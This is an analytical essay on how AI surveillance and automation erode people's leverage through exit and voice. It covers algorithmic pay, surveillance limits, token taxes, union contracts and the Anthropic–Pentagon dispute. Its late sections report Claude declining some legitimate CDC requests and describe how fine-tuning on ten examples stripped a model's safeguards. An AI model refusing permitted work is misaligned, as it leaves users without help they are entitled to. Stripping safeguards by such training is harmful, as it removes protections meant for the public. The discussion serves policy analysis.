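A government that restrains itself because a citizen could leave stops doing so if monitoring keeps her from leaving, whether through an automatic travel ban or through her fear that agents would follow her abroad or punish her parents.

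A government can also use data to find the people who were never able to leave. Suppose it can take a benefit worth 1 from each of 100 protesters, including any who then leave, and values keeping each protester at 1.5. It knows that 70 would leave if it ignored them, but not which 70. Giving way to everyone is worth 150 to it and ignoring everyone is worth 145, so it gives way. This protects the 30 who cannot leave, but only while the government cannot tell them apart from the others. If records of their debts, relatives and job applications reveal who they are, it can ignore them and give way to the other 70, which is worth 180.

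Making voice harder does more harm when those in power can take a little at a time, as in Gehlbach's game. It also matters a great deal to people who cannot leave and whose only leverage is a strike, because monitoring that breaks up the strike removes that leverage.

### Monitoring at work

The food-delivery company Deliveroo used software in Italy that scored riders on reliability and participation, and gave those with high scores priority for future work. The software lowered a rider's score for a late cancellation, whether the rider had been lazy, ill or on strike, so it could penalize strikers without any manager deciding to. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that disregarding the reason for a cancellation was discriminatory.

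Employers can also use data to pay each worker differently. Suppose three couriers would accept no less than $4, $6 and $8 for a delivery. A company that needs all three and must pay a single rate has to offer $8 each, or $24 in total. If it can estimate each courier's minimum and pay only that, the total falls to $18. The first two couriers then no longer earn more because the third has better alternatives.

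Personal rates also make it harder to see a shared grievance. *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI* (Levine, 2026) recalls that in 1902 the price of kosher meat in New York jumped from 12 to 18 cents a pound. Two women, Fanny Levy and Sarah Edelson, organized a boycott door to door. About 20,000 people joined the protest, and within weeks the price was down to 14 cents. If every household had seen a different price in an app, the women would not have known which price to put on their flyers. Levine, an official at the city's consumer and worker protection agency, offers this as a warning and does not measure how common such pricing is.

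In 2025, Reuben Binns and colleagues published one of the few detailed studies of algorithmic pay, covering 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing system in 2023, the share of the fare it typically kept rose from 25 to 29 percent, and on some trips it kept more than half. Drivers' pay also became harder to predict. The researchers could not see which information Uber's formula used, so they could not tell whether it estimated what each driver would accept.

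Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, argues that exit and voice are too weak to protect workers in such conditions. A worker who quits may find that other employers use similar software, so changing jobs may not change the rules she works under. Some job applicants with non-Western names already change their profiles to get past hiring software, but this doesn't make the software fairer. A guaranteed income would let people leave bad jobs but wouldn't change how those jobs work. Complaining is also difficult for workers who can't find out how an employer uses their data.

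Capasso wants workers to have an equal part in making the rules before an employer introduces a system. But a vote on workplace rules is a form of voice in Hirschman's broad sense, so her argument is stronger against relying on individual resignations and late complaints than against voice in general. It also doesn't show that exit is useless, because an employer competing for scarce workers has a reason to drop software they hate.

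### Errors, evasion and backlash

Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 100 of a city's million adults would organize a protest, and a program correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. The police get a list of about 10,090 names, and fewer than one in a hundred is an organizer. They can shorten the list by flagging only the most suspicious people, but then they miss more organizers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls the result "threshold whiplash", in which governments tighten control and then abruptly loosen it, as China has done.

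A government that doesn't mind arresting innocent people can tolerate many false alarms. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined an app that police used in Xinjiang, in western China. The app flagged people for investigation if they used too much electricity or avoided their neighbors. The authorities detained perhaps a million people in the region. Xu notes that repression on this scale can bring sanctions, economic damage and backlash, which is why stable dictatorships usually prefer to choose their targets.

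Officials may also misuse what they learn or keep it to themselves. A Chinese county leader's career depends on keeping order, so he has a reason to hide signs of unrest from his superiors. Officials in Zhengzhou used health codes to keep angry depositors away, and the authorities punished five of the officials after the story caused an outcry.

People learn to avoid monitoring or to give it misleading data. Capasso cites research on delivery riders who rode slowly to avoid distant jobs or disguised their location. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users installed software to get around the block. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that these people then joined Twitter and Facebook and read censored Wikipedia pages about politics. Evasion works better against a block than against spyware, because people who don't know they are being watched have no reason to hide.

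Visible repression can draw attention to the people it is meant to silence. In a 2020 study of Saudi Arabia, Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel found that imprisonment deterred prominent critics from dissenting online again, but other well-known people continued to dissent, and the prisoners' followers criticized the ruling family more than before. Nandong uses a formal model in *State surveillance and collective dissent* to show that surveillance can either frighten people or help them coordinate, because it also gives them information about what the status quo is worth.

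China's cameras did not prevent the protests of November 2022. A fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Ürümqi, and many Chinese believed that pandemic barriers had trapped the victims. Within days, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities held up blank sheets of paper. Almost everyone had lived under similar restrictions, so people could assume that others were angry too. The police used phone data to track down participants, but on December 7 the government dropped most of the restrictions. The protests were probably only part of the reason, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering.

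Citizens can use the same technology against those in power. In September 2025 the government of Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people already angry about corruption protested in the streets. The police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next. Thousands of protesters then used Discord, a chat service for video gamers, to debate who should replace him, and their choice, Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister.

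Protesters in Belarus had less success after the disputed 2020 presidential election. Activists published the names of police officers who had beaten demonstrators, and a programmer showed that software could identify some officers behind their masks. Hackers later broke into the interior ministry's databases and copied passport records and recorded phone calls. But most of the police and army stayed loyal, Russia offered its support, and Alexander Lukashenko remained president.

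## What could keep exit and voice effective?

Belarusians could not remove Alexander Lukashenko while the police and army obeyed him, and more information would not have changed that. Proposals for protecting exit and voice from AI therefore mostly try to preserve pressure on those in charge. Some would keep governments dependent on their people, some would keep leaving a worthwhile option, and others would make it easier or safer to speak up. Few have been tried with AI, so much of the evidence comes from older laws and technologies.

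### Taxing AI use

A government that relies on wage taxes loses revenue when AI replaces workers. Irwin and colleagues propose recovering some of it through a token tax. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often bill by the token. The tax would add a percentage to the bill and go to the country where the customer is. If a Greek household paid an American company $200 a year for an AI service, a 10 percent tax would bring Greece $20, wherever the company kept its computers or booked its profits.

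A company could underpay the tax by reporting fewer tokens than it sold, so the cloud provider that runs the model would check the company's figures against its own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the system that produces the text. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the first two methods work reliably. A firm that ran a freely available model on its own machines could avoid the tax entirely unless governments tracked advanced chips. The United States has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services and might do so again, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together.

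One proposal is for governments to pass a tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, but to phase it in only once AI profits are enormous. That would leave a later government to collect a tax it might not want.

The tax probably would not keep a government dependent on its people, because a government that lived on AI revenue would resemble a rentier state. Applying the tax only to final consumers helps a little, since the government would collect more if ordinary people had money to spend on AI.

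The proposal's exemption for AI that businesses use to produce something else also makes the tax less effective at protecting jobs. Suppose an accountant costs her employer $50,000 a year, including $12,000 in tax, and AI could do her work for $45,000. If neither were taxed, she would be cheaper, at $38,000. A 12 percent tax on the AI would raise its cost to $50,400 and save her job, but her employer would be exempt from paying it.

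### Sharing ownership

Governments could also give people a share of the capital that replaces them. A 2025 American law puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7 percent annual return, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is far too little to live on.

Even in a democracy, a payment from a public fund lasts only as long as politicians keep voting for it. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the dividend depended on the normal budget process. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount, but the legislature has usually paid less.

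Shares in a person's name are harder to take back, and they usually come with votes in the company. But people can sell them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up owning much of Russian industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop shareholders from taking their money out of the country.

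### Posts that only people may hold

A law could reserve some police, military and administrative posts for people, so that a ruler would still need many people to obey. It would have to reserve enough posts that the ruler could not fill them all with people he trusts. Suppose that clearing a square takes 500 police officers and that one in five would refuse to attack a crowd. About 100 would then refuse. If machines do most of the work and the ruler needs only 50 officers, he can pick the 50 he trusts most.

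Existing rules are weaker than this. American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each attack. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, partly because they tend to defer to the software. Officials who only approved a machine's recommendations would not have stopped Wolfgang Kapp. To be an effective check, an official needs the authority to refuse, and the machine must be unable to proceed without her approval.

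Rulers could also fill the reserved posts with loyalists or recruit abroad, as Bahrain's royal family did. A country that kept slower human soldiers might fear losing a war to one that did not, so these rules would be easier to keep if rival states adopted them too.

### Keeping exit worthwhile

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but no country has a general duty to let them in. Travel documents can help. In 1922 the League of Nations created the Nansen passport for Russian refugees, many of whom the Soviet government had stripped of citizenship. More than 50 governments came to recognize it. A modern version could help Belarusian exiles who cannot renew their passports at their country's embassies.

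Countries that expect to need fewer foreign workers could promise now to admit one another's citizens, as members of the European Union already do. But such a promise lasts only while governments want to keep it. When Britain left the Union, the arrangement ended for most British citizens.

Within a country, benefits that follow workers from job to job make it easier to quit. Brigitte Madrian estimated in 1994 that fear of losing health insurance reduced voluntary job changes among insured American workers from 16 to 12 percent a year. Banning contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor can also help. Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr found that hourly wages rose by 2 to 3 percent after Oregon banned such contracts for low-paid workers in 2008. These reforms make exit more useful only when another employer is hiring.

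Data portability is the right to take one's records to another service. In 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone companies, and Brian Viard found that the two largest companies then cut their prices. Europeans have had a general right to take their personal data with them since 2018, but this does little to reduce lock-in, because a user who downloads her photographs still leaves her friends behind. If platforms had to pass messages to each other, she could move and still keep in touch with her friends. The EU now requires this of WhatsApp when rival messaging services ask for it.

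### Making it safer to speak

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it protects only those whose job is to deal with serious safety risks. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who discovered that her company was helping a government to track protesters would probably have to rely on older laws, which mainly protect people who report something illegal.

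Banning punishment for speaking up may not be enough to keep voice effective. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that in 82 percent of cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, pushed out or given a different role. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where they can receive a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in industries without such rewards. Money can make up for much of what employees lose by speaking up, but only while somebody in power wants the information enough to pay for it.

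Limits on surveillance would protect a wider group. The EU restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but it allows exceptions for serious crimes and exempts national security. Police can get around even strict bans. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco, which bans them from using facial recognition, had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them.

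In 2025 Hungary banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify participants. More than 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police later said they would not punish the participants. Being identified is less frightening when there are too many marchers to punish, but a few hundred people marching alone would not have had that protection.

*Who's Got the Power* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, warns that employers can use data and predictions about workers' behavior to discourage them from organizing, and that no US federal privacy law adequately prevents this. Union organizers reported that employers used monitoring tools against them in 14 percent of private-sector union election campaigns from 1999 to 2003, and in 32 percent from 2016 to 2021.

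### What union contracts do

Unions can negotiate protections that the law does not provide. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025. The survey asked whether their contracts required employers to give notice of new monitoring tools, explain how they would use the data, limit what they collected, let workers see the data, let them correct it, or let them dispute decisions based on it.

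| Answer | Share of members |
|---|---|
| At least one of the six protections | 38% |
| Don't know | 42% |
| Notice of new monitoring tools | 23% |
| Explanation of how the employer will use the data | 18% |
| Right to correct the data | 12% |

The survey measures what members believe, and many had evidently not read their contracts. Reported protections were also more common among members with older contracts. Of members whose last contract dated from 2021 or earlier, 51 percent reported at least one protection, compared with 36 percent of those with a contract from 2024 or 2025.

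About a quarter of union members said they understood how monitoring affected their jobs but had no meaningful say over technology at work. Hertel-Fernandez calls this a "knowledge-input gap". Workers who are told about a camera can object to it, but their employer can still ignore them. Members of unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a protection. The difference remained after adjusting for industry and union, but it does not prove that preparing to strike won the protection.

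Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts had much more leverage. About 45,000 of them went on strike for three days in October 2024 and closed ports from Maine to Texas. JPMorgan analysts estimated the cost at up to $4.5 billion a day. The dockworkers' contract, ratified in February 2025, raises wages by about 62 percent over six years and bars equipment that works without any human involvement. Ports can add partly automated cranes but, according to press reports, must hire at least one more worker for each.

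The dockworkers won because ships could not unload without them. Their contract expires in September 2030, and the union's bargaining power then will depend partly on how well it has kept automation out. The Center for American Progress describes other unions bargaining over job losses, surveillance and a share of the gains from AI. Workers have less bargaining power if their employer can already replace them, and a contract doesn't help people the employer never hires.

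### Acting while people are still needed

The dockworkers' timing illustrates a more general argument that people should seek lasting rights while those in power still depend on them. Acemoglu and Robinson explained the spread of the vote this way, and Irwin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the token tax.

Suppose that a general strike would cost a government $100 billion today. The strikers want a constitutional right to a share of AI income, which would cost the government $90 billion over the coming decades. The government would agree, because the strike would cost more. If people wait until machines do most of the work, the same strike might cost the government only $20 billion, and it would refuse. People would also be foolish to settle today for one generous payment and a promise of more later, because the government would have no reason to keep that promise once machines did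 most of the work.

A government that expects strikes to lose power has a reason to stall. It could appoint a commission to report in six years, when a strike would put less pressure on it.

The government could still repeal the right after people win it. Suppose that ten years later, machines do the work and honoring the right still costs the government $80 billion. If repeal would cost it $20 billion in lost support and trouble with the courts, the government will repeal the right. The right will last only if something other than people's work makes repeal cost more than $80 billion.

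### Who would enforce the rights?

Some rights have outlasted the need that helped to produce them. Britain ended conscription in 1960 but kept the voting rights it had granted in 1918. However, it still needed its people's work, and no government could expect its officials to help it cancel elections.

The American South is a less comforting example. About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army during the Civil War, and the Republican Party wanted Black votes afterwards. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. By the end of the century, Republicans could win national elections without the South, and the federal government had largely stopped enforcing the amendment there. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after it adopted new voting rules.

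Nobody had repealed the Fifteenth Amendment, and Congress relied on it to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965, so a written right can be useful to a later movement. But the civil rights movement also had economic leverage. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black passengers boycotted a bus company that got most of its fares from them. People would lose that leverage if their work and spending no longer mattered.

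Courts are the obvious institutions to protect exit and voice, but judges need other people to carry out their rulings. Foreign governments could also intervene, but they may have their own reasons not to. If rulers come to depend on AI instead of officials, those who could still protect exit and voice include the companies that supply the AI and the AI systems themselves.

### Can AI refuse in place of officials?

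A supplier can refuse to sell, or set conditions on the sale. A developer can also train a system to refuse certain orders, which would work even when nobody from the company was watching. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found that it declined some requests related to the agency's work. Anthropic helped fix the problem. An army's system might decline to fire on a crowd, but it might also decline something it should do.

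Whoever can retrain an AI system may be able to remove its refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues disabled many of the safeguards in one of OpenAI's models by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A government with its own copy of a capable model could do this without asking anyone. Trained refusals would therefore need outside testing and some protection against changes, and a ruler planning a coup would try to control both the testing and the protection.

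### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Refusal by a supplier has already had one serious test. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses."

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

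On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The second threat would have taken away Anthropic's option to exit, much as the tsars took away the peasants'. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

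The department was mainly concerned that a supplier might interfere with an operation it disliked. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to alter its model. He also cited an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department's position. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over the military's lawful use of technology it relies on.

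### Two courts disagree

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but found that the much broader ban was unconstitutional retaliation for criticizing the government and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery. Lin also noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before he called it a risk.

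Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review it. On September 25 that court upheld it by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a system to deny its function, and the majority decided that this depends on the company's conduct and requires no bad motive. Anthropic argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever.

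The two rulings are partly compatible because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. The rulings conflict more directly over free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views, while the majority in Washington found that the department had excluded it for rejecting a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same pressure to obey. CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, also fears that the ruling lets the government coerce its suppliers (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

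On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September decision remained in force.

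Whatever the courts decide, the dispute shows how much weaker a supplier's refusal can be than a refusal by officials. Anthropic's two limits existed only in its contract, and the company could neither see directly how the department used Claude nor enforce the limits by technical means. Kapp's civil servants and bankers could each withhold a particular signature or payment, and he could not replace them within days. Hegseth, by contrast, said he had many other suppliers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

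### Companies that nobody elected

Suppliers with enough power to stop a government would create another danger, because Americans can vote out a president but not the head of an AI company. A company whose software ran the tax offices and the army could threaten to withdraw it over an unlawful order, but also over a tax on its profits. Amodei himself said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

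The civil servants who defied Kapp were also unelected, but there were many of them, with different opinions and interests, and none could have brought down a government alone. An AI company's decision may rest with a handful of executives. Refusals trained into a single widely used model would concentrate the decision in the same way.

Elected legislatures could set the limits instead. A law could forbid the government to use AI for mass surveillance of its citizens, whichever company supplied the AI, and list the orders that military systems must refuse. Independent inspectors could test the systems, and the government could buy from several companies so that no single company could disable the government. These measures would answer much of the objection about unelected companies. A president who controlled an obedient machine army could still ignore the law and the inspectors, so inspections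 would need to begin while the president still depended on human soldiers.
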